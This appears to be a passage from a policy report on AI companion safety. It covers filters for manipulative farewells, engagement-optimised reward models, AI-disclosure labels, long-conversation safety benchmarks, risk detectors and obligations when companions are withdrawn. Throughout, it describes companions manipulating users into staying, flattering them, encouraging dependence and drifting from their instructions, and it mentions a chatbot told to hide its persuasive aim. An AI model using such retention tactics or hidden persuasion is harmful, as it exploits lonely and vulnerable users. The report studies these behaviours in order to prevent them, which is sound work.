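The last layer is an output filter on the companion's drafts. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes one for unprompted messages from a companion called Lita. Before Lita could send one, a separate call to a language model determined whether it should. The filter blocked the message if, for example, the user had just closed the conversation or had left three unprompted messages unanswered. It was instructed to block messages in doubtful cases.

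A filter that looks for alarming words would catch a suicide threat but miss "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which is manipulative only because of when it comes. The filter therefore has to check the user's last message as well. Detecting goodbyes is easy when users say them, and De Freitas and colleagues did it fairly accurately with a list of 60 expressions. However, they found an explicit goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations on the three services they examined, though in more than half of the longest ones. Most people close the app without saying goodbye, and a filter for farewells can't help if the pressure comes in a notification the next morning.

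### Training for engagement

A company can end up with a manipulative companion without writing a single manipulative instruction. An early example of how comes from Chai, whose researchers published *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict whether a reply would keep someone talking. In the simplest version:

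score of a reply = estimated probability that the user answers it, given the conversation so far

The chatbot then drafted several replies, four in one set of tests, and the software sent whichever scored highest. If a user wrote that she should get some sleep, "Goodnight" might score 0.2, "Sleep well, how was your day?" 0.5, and "Wait, I need to tell you something" 0.9, so the software would send the last one.

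The method worked as Chai intended. In live tests, the best version made conversations up to 70% longer, and over 30% more users came back. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who keep talking are enjoying themselves. But in the experiments on goodbyes, many people kept typing because they were polite, curious or annoyed. This scoring rule would count each of their messages as a success.

Chai's model from 2023 is primitive by today's standards, and the paper doesn't show how Chai trains its companions now. In the 2025 audit, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that had any, so a history of training for engagement doesn't determine how an app will behave. Irvine and colleagues also tried scores based on users' star ratings and on which replies users asked the chatbot to redo. These scores at least reflect users' opinions, although the research on sycophancy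 suggests that scoring by opinion rewards flattery.

Meta's leaked plan to bring users back with unprompted messages applies the same logic between conversations. An unprompted message can be kind, such as one asking how an exam went. But if the company keeps only messages that bring people back, it will tend to keep the ones that are hardest to ignore.

### Does a subscription give a company better incentives?

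A company that sells advertising earns more from each extra hour of chat. A company that charges a flat fee earns nothing more and has to pay for the computing, so it has less reason to keep users from leaving when they say goodnight, though it does have a reason to keep them from cancelling. In an invented example, a subscription costs $10 a month and an hour of chat costs the company 10 cents.

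- A casual user chats for 10 hours a month, which leaves the company $9. With a 10% chance of cancelling each month, she stays for 10 months on average and brings in $90.
- A deeply attached user chats for 60 hours, which leaves $4. With a 4% chance of cancelling, he stays for 25 months and brings in $100.

The attached user is worth slightly more to the company, even though he costs six times as much to serve. A subscription therefore gives the company less reason to stop users from ending a chat and more reason to stop them from leaving for good. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study had decided to delete her app after an exam, but her companion's farewell made her second-guess the decision.

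The audit offers only weak evidence for preferring subscriptions to advertising. The three apps with advertisements pressed users to stay in 43% of replies, compared with 29% for Replika and Character.AI, which had no advertisements. But Chai had advertisements and the lowest rate of the five, and most of these apps earned money in several ways. Flourish, the best performer overall, sold no premium extras at the time.

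How a company measures success may matter as much as how it charges. According to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025), OpenAI judges success by whether users return, not by how long they stay. That removes one reason to stretch out a conversation, but a companion that makes users feel obliged to return every evening would also score well. A company could instead ask users a month later whether they are glad they spent the time. A flat subscription without message limits is probably better than advertising or charging by the message, but it can't replace a rule about goodbyes.

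### Reminders that the companion is an AI

New York and California require some chatbots to remind users that they aren't human. The obvious objection is that users already know. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a similar reminder, a label identifying the chatbot as AI, on 1,500 British adults who talked to a chatbot arguing for a political policy. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, and 30% of those shown no label remembered seeing one. The chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one.

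A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including its orders to persuade them and to hide that aim. Their views moved by only 6.3 points. Disclosing the chatbot's aim halved its influence, while the label alone had no noticeable effect.

These were short political conversations, so the results may not apply to someone who has loved a companion for a year. But Cheng and colleagues found something similar with personal advice, where flattering replies had much the same effect whether participants thought they came from an AI or a person.

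Repeated reminders that a chatbot isn't human could even do harm. In an opinion paper described in the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them. Reminding an isolated person that their one source of comfort isn't human may make them feel more alone. In the most extreme case, they warn, it could feed a wish to leave this world and join the companion. They present this as a risk for others to study and haven't measured how often it happens.

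Their point about confiding seems to conflict with the finding that people disclose more to a chatbot they believe is human, but both can be true because some people want a listener who understands and others want one who can't gossip. Either way, the company should disclose that the companion is an AI at the start and whenever a user sincerely asks. The case for repeating this every few hours is much weaker for users who never doubted it.

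A company could instead tell users something they don't know, such as "We choose this companion's replies partly because they keep people chatting." Nobody seems to have tested such a notice on companion users. Its effect might fade with repetition, and its value depends on the company telling the truth.

### Prompts to take a break

The objection that users already know is weaker here, because absorbed people lose track of time. Kaffee and colleagues found this among the themes in Reddit posts about companions. A professional who assessed Replika for *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* said, "I could have spent all night on it".

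ChatGPT began showing "gentle reminders" to take breaks during long sessions on 4 August 2025, as MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* (2025) reported. According to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, safety researchers had suggested the idea months earlier, after a study of heavy users published that March. They weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small. The company acted after reports of severe effects on some users. A break prompt takes very little work to build, so OpenAI could have tried it while staff argued about the study.

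How well such prompts work probably depends on timing. In *FocusBuddy* (2026), 20 desk workers used a virtual pet on a water bottle that prompted them to take healthy breaks. Eight complained that prompts came at bad moments, such as during a presentation. The pet looked sad when they skipped a prompt, which one participant said made a short delay "feel like a penalty". These people weren't using companions, but a companion company could easily make both mistakes. A prompt will seem callous if it interrupts a widower who is describing the funeral, and a prompt meant to protect users' health becomes another way to make them feel guilty if the companion delivers it with a sigh.

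The prompt should therefore wait for a lull in the conversation and come from the app rather than the companion. The companion must then let the user leave. The prompt is useless if he reads it and types goodnight, but the companion replies that it has one more thing to tell him.

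## Can a companion understand a situation well enough to respond safely?

A companion can follow every fixed rule and still misread the person it is talking to. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of chats donated by Replika and Character.AI users, contains two examples. When one man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, it asked him for his name. Another user's companion encouraged her to see a therapist, which most safety rules would count as a good reply, but she answered that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself.

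### Messages that look harmless one at a time

The message "I'm going to kill him when he gets home" could be a line from a novel, an exaggerated complaint or a threat. OpenAI acknowledges that people talk to ChatGPT about violence in fictional, historical, political and personal contexts as well as dangerous ones. A classifier that scores each message separately can't reliably distinguish these uses.

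Some dangers become visible only across several messages. Suppose a man tells his companion that he didn't get a job, and it says he can always talk to it. A week later he says he skipped his brother's birthday because "you're easier to talk to anyway", and it says it loves their evenings together. He mentions that he has stopped seeing his counsellor to save money, and it praises him for taking charge of his budget. In the third week he says he has finally put all his papers in order, and it congratulates him. Two days later he writes, "Thanks for everything. You've been the best part of this year", and it wishes him good night.

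Every message on both sides would pass a filter. Carrying old risk scores forward wouldn't help either, because none of them was high. The danger shows only when someone combines the clues. Suppose one user in 1,000 is at serious risk, and each of the man's five messages is four times as common among people at risk as among everyone else. After n such messages,

odds that he is at risk = (1 / 999) × 4ⁿ

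One message gives a probability of about 0.4%, which is too low to justify doing anything. Five messages give just over 50%. The calculation overstates the probability because it treats the messages as independent evidence, when a man who has lost out on a job might drop his counsellor purely to save money. But even a much lower probability would justify asking him directly how he is.

Emotional dependence develops even more slowly. One evening's chat can't show that a woman now talks to her companion every evening, or that she used to spend those evenings with friends.

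### How small failure rates add up

Long use also gives a safeguard more chances to fail. If it fails with probability p on each risky turn, and the failures are independent, then over n turns

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Even a safeguard that fails only once in 1,000 risky turns has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of failing at least once over 500 such turns. Someone who brings up a painful subject ten times a day reaches 500 in 50 days.

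In a long chat, one bad reply probably makes another more likely, because it becomes part of the text that shapes the next one. In the attacks that *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes, the models' replies didn't recover even when the simulated user's messages became safer.

Models can also follow their instructions less closely as a conversation goes on. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, perhaps because the instructions made up a shrinking part of the text. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models instructed to be cold became more empathetic over 100 turns, moving back towards their usual manner. If a company tells its companion to limit its warmth, the companion may drift in the same way.

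*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models often drift from their normal assistant character when emotionally vulnerable users confide in them. The people who most need good replies may therefore be the most likely to set off this drift. In one test conversation, the model Qwen 3 32B encouraged a user's plan to withdraw from other people and missed a possible allusion to suicide.

Early failures can look mild. In the simulated mental health conversations in *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), about half of the boundary failures were overly certain reassurance, and about 12% were language that encouraged dependence or exclusivity.

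At one failure per 1,000 turns, users average half a failure each over 500 turns. If failures come in runs of ten, about 5% of users encounter any, rather than 39%, but each of them gets ten bad replies in a row. For a user in danger, that is probably far worse than a single bad reply.

### Do longer conversations go wrong more often?

In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) built 1,300 test situations covering 13 kinds of harm, including self-harm, manipulation and control. Each situation combines an invented user, a companion character suited to that user, and a scene likely to bring out a particular failure. One language model played the user and was told which failure to provoke. The model being tested received only its character description and the conversation.

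The researchers tested ten models on the situations at four lengths and used another model to judge whether the companion had shown the harmful behaviour. On a sample of 390 dialogues, this judge agreed closely with human annotators (κ = 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

| Length of dialogue | Unsafe dialogues, average of ten models | GPT-5.6 Luna (safest overall) | Qwen3-32B (least safe overall) |
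|---|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 9.8% | 1.2% | 23.0% |
| 3 turns | 19.7% | 3.5% | 40.5% |
| 5 turns | 25.1% | 5.1% | 51.3% |
| 7 turns | 28.1% | 5.4% | 57.9% |

In the seven-turn dialogues that went wrong, 84% of the first failures came after the opening reply, so a one-turn test would have missed them. Seven replies give a model more chances to fail than one, so the table doesn't show that models get worse as a conversation goes on. The published figures imply that the failure rate among dialogues that were still safe fell from about 6% at each of turns two and three to about 3% at each of turns six and seven. This may be because the situations most likely to go wrong had already done so.

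Liao and colleagues also conclude that the five safest models still do worse on relational harms (9.5% unsafe) than on other harms (6.4%). Nearly all of this gap comes from one category, "infidelity", in which a companion expresses attachment to somebody else. Without it, the relational categories average about 6.5%. Such a remark may well hurt a jealous user, but it seems less serious than manipulation.

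Seven turns is also very short for a relationship. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 days of conversation, with up to seven turns a day. They tested six models with simulated users in four age groups, from 3–6 to 19–29. For each age group, they covered six kinds of risk at three levels of psychological vulnerability, which made 432 trials across the six models.

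Each simulated user had traits, such as separation anxiety, stored as numbers between 0 and 1. After each day, a model adjusted the numbers by up to 0.2 based on the conversation, and the new values shaped what the user said next. The software also gave the companion relevant memories of earlier days. GPT-4.1 then scored each day's safety from 0 to 4, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of three experts on 100 sample episodes (weighted κ = 0.79).

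The models were better at handling explicit dangers than at supporting someone without taking over. With young adults, they averaged 1.9 for encouraging autonomy and 2.1 for helping the user connect with other people. All six were also worse at keeping a proper distance from moderately vulnerable teenagers than from highly or less vulnerable ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that open distress triggers a model's safeguards while subtle testing of limits does not. If so, a company that tests its companion only on obvious crises will miss some of the companion's worst behaviour.

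The paper's main claim is that short tests overstate safety, and that the estimate settles only after about 20 days, or 140 turns. The measure behind this claim is weak because it can fall even when a model's behaviour doesn't change. It is the share of trials whose average score so far is at least as high as their first-day score, and by day 30 it had fallen to between 38% and 56%, depending on the model. Suppose a model never changes, and each day it has a 90% chance of scoring 4, the maximum, and a 10% chance of scoring 3. Most of its trials would start at 4, and a single 3 would then keep their average below 4 for good. After 30 days, only about 14% of all its trials would still count as having kept their starting level.

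A running average also changes less with each added day, so the curve would tend to flatten whatever the model did. The figure of 140 turns is therefore not a reliable minimum. A chart of each day's average score would have been more informative. Long tests are still a good idea, because some situations arise only after weeks.

### Detecting risk that builds up

Liao and colleagues used the failures they found to train a classifier, CompanionGuard. They cut off each failed dialogue just after the first harmful reply and labelled it unsafe, then used the same dialogue without that exchange as a safe example, so the classifier could learn to recognise when a conversation went wrong.

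CompanionGuard classified 74% of new test examples correctly, compared with 49% for the general safety classifier it was built from. Claude Sonnet 5 classified 72% correctly with no special training. CompanionGuard wrongly flagged 27% of the safe examples, which would make it unusable for intrusive interventions. Most ordinary chat should cause fewer false alarms, because these examples came from just before a failure.

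CompanionGuard did worse on real conversations than on simulated ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful cases found with the share of flags that are right, was 0.77 on the simulated test but 0.59 and 0.42 on two collections of real companion chats. A perfect detector would score 1. In the second collection, CompanionGuard was right 74% of the time, while calling every conversation safe would have been right 70% of the time.

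Nguyen and colleagues started from real chats instead. They defined 14 behaviours that may point to emotional overreliance, such as deferring to the companion's judgement or claiming that only the companion can meet the user's needs. They listed relational harms separately to see how often reliance and harm occurred together. Human annotators then read 114 chats from 110 adults, leaving out pure role-play.

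At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the chats, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Visible harm appeared in 12 chats, or 10.5%. The two most common behaviours were treating the AI as a genuine companion and sharing one's private life, which are what many people use companions for, so the 63.2% is not a rate of overreliance. Five chats contained 61% of the messages with these behaviours, so heavy reliance was concentrated in a few people.

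The researchers also asked three openly available language models to detect each behaviour, and at least one set-up worked satisfactorily for 12 of the 14. Three features of the test made this easier than real monitoring:

- One test message in five showed the behaviour, far more than in ordinary chat.
- The models could read up to five turns after the message, which a live system can't do without waiting.
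- The researchers picked the best set-up for each behaviour using the same data that they scored it on.

A detector's flags are much less reliable when true cases are rare. Emotional dependence on the AI appeared in 178 of about 12,700 user messages. Suppose a detector finds 78% of such messages, and 78% of its flags are correct when one message in five is a true case. Applied to all the messages, it would find about 139 true cases and wrongly flag about 690 others, so only one flag in six would be correct. The real proportion might be higher, because the researchers deliberately included difficult negative examples.

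The two behaviours that no model detected were users saying they no longer need to talk to other people and users compulsively returning to the companion. These come close to the definition of emotional dependence, but the chats contained only six examples of them. A company could find compulsive return more easily in its usage logs than in the text of the chats. The study also provides little evidence of how dependence grows, because half of the chat histories with usable dates covered less than three hours.

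Nguyen and colleagues recommend gentle responses when the evidence is weak. If a user keeps asking whether her boyfriend is right for her, the companion could first ask what she thinks, which does little harm even when the detector is wrong.

### Can a model stand in for a lonely user?

Both simulations depend on a language model behaving like a person who wants company. Liao and colleagues tried four models in the user's role, with the same 130 situations and three companions, and the share of unsafe dialogues ranged from 5% to 19% depending on the model. They chose the model that produced the most failures, which is sensible for finding weaknesses but means the results can't be used to estimate what real users experience.

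Shen and colleagues used different models to play users of different ages. GPT-4o played the youngest children and the young adults, the two age groups with the lowest safety scores. The low scores may reflect something about those ages or about how GPT-4o plays a user.

Research outside companionship also gives reasons for caution about testing AI with simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people using AI to complete tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and lacked realistic frustration, which made the AI look more successful than it was.

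*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. One user simulator based on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its responses depended mostly on whether the assistant was factually right, and it sometimes corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude came closer to real users on this point, though they pushed back too often overall.

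Tests with simulated users can make a companion look better than it is. A man who is convinced that his friends despise him may not calm down when his companion makes a sound argument, but a simulated user might. Simulated dependence has a deeper problem, because the user's loneliness is a number that another model adjusts. These tests can show how a companion treats someone who acts dependent, but not whether it makes people dependent.

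Simulation is still worth using, because no researcher should leave a distressed 14-year-old with a companion for a month to see what goes wrong. Companies could check their simulators by repeating Huang's method with donated companion chats. They would stop each chat partway through, have the simulator write the next message and compare it with what the person wrote.

### Building contextual capability

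Companies can improve a companion's judgement by training it on cases that clinicians have written. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on its 2025 changes to ChatGPT. Pairs of cases that end with the same message would probably be especially useful, because a model can give the right reply to both only by using the history. For example, two conversations could end with "I've put all my papers in order", one after a house move and the other after three weeks like those of the man above.

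A system also needs access to that history. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A separate model writes the notes, and clinicians helped decide when it should write them and how long ChatGPT should consider them. ChatGPT uses them only for serious safety concerns. In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, safe replies increased by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the 39% could mean a rise from 50% to about 70%, or from 20% to about 28%.

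The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contain mistakes. A false note that a user has talked about suicide could make ChatGPT respond too cautiously to her in later conversations. The method also works only if something in the earlier conversation seemed worth noting. In the invented example, the man's first few messages might not have led to a note.

A larger model may read a difficult conversation better, but it costs more and can be slower. If it costs ten times as much per message and handles 1% of messages, the company's total computing bill rises by 9%. The delay is harder to avoid. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) reports that the company first sent conversations showing signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models, then switched many of them to GPT-5 Instant to answer more quickly.

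Companies also need to test their companions in the languages and dialects their users speak. Nguyen and colleagues studied only English speakers, and Liao and colleagues left other languages to future work. Even within English, a teenager who writes "I'm dead" is usually laughing, while one who writes "unalive" may be avoiding a word she expects a filter to catch. A company could ask clinicians who know a dialect to rewrite its test cases in that dialect, then compare how often the companion misses the danger in each version.

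Published costs are scarce. Training CompanionGuard took about 30 minutes on eight high-end chips, which probably cost less than $100 to rent for that time. Expert time is likely to be the main expense. If clinicians spend half an hour on each of 200 cases in each of ten languages, at $100 an hour, the bill is $100,000. OpenAI could easily afford that, but it would be a serious expense for a small start-up, though a group of start-ups could share the cases.

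### What should a companion remember?

Persistent memory would let a system notice that someone is getting worse. It also deepens attachment, as it did for the teenagers who felt that leaving would mean losing a shared history. And it gives the company an intimate record that thieves could steal or the company could use for its own ends. Nguyen and colleagues warn that monitoring for relational risk can become surveillance, particularly if a company keeps the results as a profile or uses them to increase engagement.

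California's SB 1119, officially named Adam's Law, requires companies to disable persistent memory by default for users under 18 from July 2027, according to the text on CalMatters. Only a parent with a linked account can change the setting. For users aged 16 and 17, however, a company may turn memory on by default if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening its safeguards, such as limits on long conversations.

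The law's definition of persistent memory excludes information necessary for a child's safety, so a company could presumably keep a note that a boy talked about suicide on Monday without storing the name of his favourite band. This seems the best way to resolve the dilemma for adults too. The system can keep a short-lived safety record separate from the memory that makes a companion feel like an old friend, so users can switch off that memory without losing the safety record.

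OpenAI's summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they won't show that a user is becoming dependent. To detect that, a company could rely mainly on usage totals. If someone's use rises from half an hour an evening to four hours, mostly after midnight, the app can ask how they feel about it without storing anything they said.

Users should also be able to see their safety notes and dispute mistakes. Letting them delete a note immediately would be risky, because someone planning to harm themselves has a reason to delete it. A fixed expiry date would be a reasonable compromise, since it limits both how long the company holds a note and the damage a false one can do.

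### Does better understanding make a companion safer?

Understanding a user's situation can help a companion respond safely in some cases where fixed rules fail. The woman at the start of this section couldn't afford a therapist, and the companion couldn't have learned that from a rule. If it had understood her situation, it could have helped her look for a free service. Rules can also trigger responses that aren't needed, as with the novelist who gets a helpline number every evening.

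But a companion that can recognise that a user is lonely can also use that loneliness to keep them talking. The "before you go" teaser worked on people who had only just met their companion. A companion that remembers a user's estranged sister could say, as the user is leaving, that it has been thinking about the sister, which would probably work better. None of the three studies tested whether a companion that understands context better is also more persuasive, but if a company trains a model to keep people talking, a better understanding of those people would very likely help.

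Companies should address the two worries differently. When the right behaviour is the same in every situation, the company should fix it in advance. A companion never needs to discourage someone from leaving, however well it knows them, so better judgement would not help. Adam's Law takes this approach by requiring reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming that its special relationship with a child lets it understand them. If the right behaviour depends on the person, as with advice to see a therapist, the company has to improve the companion's judgement.

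Many limits need both strict enforcement and some understanding of context. Adam's Law also targets flattery that is "disproportionate to the context", which a model can't avoid without understanding the context. Greater capability therefore makes some limits easier to keep and gives the company more reason to enforce the others strictly.

A company can test whether its companion uses its understanding of a user to help her or to exploit her. It could write two histories for the same simulated user, identical except that in one her husband has just died, and have her try to cancel her subscription in both. A safe companion might be gentler with the widow. A companion that tries harder to keep her subscribed understands her situation well enough to take advantage of it.

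## What does a company owe users when it changes or closes a companion?

When a company removes a feature from a companion, replaces its model or goes bankrupt, an attached user may feel that a friend has died or turned into a stranger. Even a change that makes the product safer can therefore cause harm.

A company that has spent months encouraging someone to rely on a companion bears some responsibility for what happens when the companion changes or disappears. It may owe users some care in how it withdraws what it sold them, but it doesn't have to run the service for ever, just as a café owner doesn't have to stay open for lonely regulars.

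### Replika removes erotic role-play

In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop using Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Within days, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika without warning. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said the app was never intended for it, but users pointed to the suggestive advertisements that had drawn them in. Some users were so distressed that moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

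Researchers at Harvard Business School, led by Julian De Freitas, studied the episode in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Many users felt that a different companion had replaced the one they knew. Those who felt this more strongly tended to mourn more and value the new version less. In further studies, users of AI companions reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

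Like the study of teenagers' Reddit posts, this one can't show how many users were affected, but it helps explain why a limited change hurt so much. Replika's representatives said explicit chats made up only 5% of conversations, but users whose partner suddenly refused all intimacy may have felt rejected.

### OpenAI replaces GPT-4o, then retires it

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Users complained that the new model was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days, but only for paying subscribers. People who had used it for free now had to pay, so OpenAI was earning money from an attachment it had just disrupted.

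Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which is probably several hundred thousand people given ChatGPT's size.

OpenAI also had reasons to want users to move on from GPT-4o. It had withdrawn one version in April 2025 for flattering users too much, and GPT-4o was the model Adam Raine had used. Some of the warmth that users missed may have come from the same tendency to flatter.

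### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

In late October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, the company would limit them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lower that limit. They could still use characters in other ways, such as making stories and videos. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called these "extraordinary steps". Some teenagers mourned their characters, while others wrote that they were angry but also relieved because they had felt addicted.

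The change seems to have taken longer than planned. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, cites a sworn declaration by the company's current chief executive, Colin Adams, that the restrictions took several months. The restrictions were voluntary and may not be permanent. The Illinois Attorney General warns in *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that a new owner could reverse them.

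### Character.AI files for bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets an American company keep operating while a court supervises how it handles its debts or sells its assets. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that the service was still running, that subscriptions and billing were unchanged, and that they could export their data or delete their accounts. It linked to support resources and warned that it would wind the platform down if nobody made a suitable bid.

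The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". According to Adams's declaration, it earned $5.3 million in August 2026, roughly half from subscriptions and half from advertising, and was losing $8–9 million a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports the company's statement that legal costs contributed but that the business was unsustainable even without them. So the bankruptcy is poor evidence that safety rules make companions unaffordable. But it does show that a companion with about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of two hours a day on it, can come close to shutting down.

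The company held its auction on 1 December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform. The bidder offered over $32 million in cash and other consideration and plans to keep the service running. In early December, the court had not yet approved the sale but had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company expected to complete the deal around the end of the month.

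### What happens to the chats?

One Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, quotes this from a filing by state attorneys general. A chatbot can't guarantee that privacy, because the company holds the chats and may one day have to sell its assets to pay creditors.

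The consequences for users depend on what the company sells. Disney offered $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The deal did not include the app, the brand or the user base, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. Such a licence can transfer technology without transferring anyone's account. The buyer of the platform, however, gets users' accounts, characters and chat histories, so existing users can continue their chats.

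The states objected to what else the buyer could do with the chats. In October, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for a sale, none of which appeared in the company's template contract. The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November, when it was offering $10 million, required a court order letting the chats move without users' further consent. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) adds that Character.AI's privacy assurances lapsed on completion and that the buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for afterward.

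By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of Character.AI's assets. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Constantin's *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (2026) reports that the data for sale also included the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged. A company may create such scores to protect users, but selling them can give the buyer a list of vulnerable people.

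The states quoted the privacy policy's statement that the company did not sell personal information for money. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company argued the same policy already permitted the transfer. Very few users could have predicted from the policy which side would win.

The states did get some protection. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the court ordered the appointment of an independent privacy ombudsman to advise it on any sale. The judge also made Character.AI reveal who was behind the bidder, which had been set up the day before the company chose it. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, an investment firm.

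Character.AI now says the buyer will not receive the accounts of under-18 users or any data associated with them. This is an improvement, but it depends on the company knowing who is under 18. If a teenager lied about her age at sign-up, her chats would presumably be transferred with the adults'. Character.AI also says the buyer is committed to high standards of privacy and safety. Users would be safer if the court's order made that commitment binding.

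### Export and deletion

A company should let users download their conversations, their character's description and any saved memories in a format other services can read. Character.AI offered an export during the bankruptcy. An export can't preserve the companion itself, because another model will respond differently to the same description and history. But users would lose less of the shared history that made companions hard for teenagers to leave.

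Deletion is harder because some users may dread a stranger owning their chats, while others would be heartbroken to lose them. Active users can choose if the company tells them who the buyer is and gives them time to delete their data before the sale. People who left long ago probably won't see the notice. Rijo reports that Character.AI has had about 163 million users, so the 12 million active in a given month are about 7% of them. If the company treats silence as consent, the buyer could receive the chats of many people who don't know about the sale.

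The default should therefore depend on whether someone still uses the companion. Active users' chats could move to the buyer unless the user objects, since losing the chats would end the relationship. The company should delete inactive users' chats before the sale unless the user asks to keep them. An exception is records that courts or investigators need, which an independent custodian could hold. Risk scores should move to the buyer only if it agrees to use them solely for safety and to let them expire.

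Deleting a chat doesn't remove what a model learned from it. Character.AI discloses that it trains its models on users' interactions, and Jones points out that models can sometimes reveal personal information from their training data. In 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission obtained an order requiring WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy models built with data from children under 13. But destroying a companion's model would take the companion away from every user. That may be justified if the company took the data unlawfully and can't retrain the model without it. A company can reduce this risk by keeping minors' chats out of training from the start.

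### Notice and gradual change

| Withdrawal | Notice | What softened it |
|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | None | Restored after about seven weeks for earlier users |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | Restored within days for subscribers |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | The model had already stayed six months longer than planned |
| Character.AI for minors, 2025 | About four weeks | A shrinking daily limit and other ways to use characters |

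In both cases where the company gave no notice, it partly reversed the change. This suggests it had underestimated users' attachment, though it could also have been responding to lost revenue. Fifteen days' notice is better than none, but someone who spends two weeks in hospital could come home to find her companion gone. A month's notice seems a reasonable minimum for replacing a model, and three months for closing a service. The notice should come from the company rather than the companion, because a companion that announces its own end may sound as if it is begging for its life.

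Nobody has shown that a slow ending hurts less than a quick one. Some users may spend the notice period dreading the last day, or talk to the companion more than ever. A company that is replacing a model for ordinary commercial reasons could test this by randomly giving some users two weeks' notice and others six, then asking both groups how they are a month after the change.

### What if the old version is dangerous?

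The obvious objection to gradual withdrawal is that it leaves people exposed to a danger the company already knows about. If a companion has been encouraging suicidal users, a month's notice is a month in which it may do so again. Delay is justified only if

harm from the feature during the notice period < harm that the notice prevents

Suppose a feature causes one serious injury a week. Removing it overnight would cause 10 injuries among users attached to it, and giving four weeks' notice would reduce that to 4. The company should give notice, because the feature would cause 4 injuries during the notice period but notice would prevent 6. If the feature causes two injuries a week, it would cause 8 during the notice period, so the company should remove it at once. These figures are invented, and no company has published real ones. When the danger is grave and the company can only guess how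 much notice would help, removing the feature immediately is safer.

A company can often remove the most dangerous part first. For example, OpenAI switched to a reasoning model in cases of acute distress, even for users who had chosen GPT-4o, but those users kept GPT-4o for everything else. A company can also close a feature to new users immediately, since they have no attachment to it. Luka did something similar when it restored erotic role-play only for earlier users.

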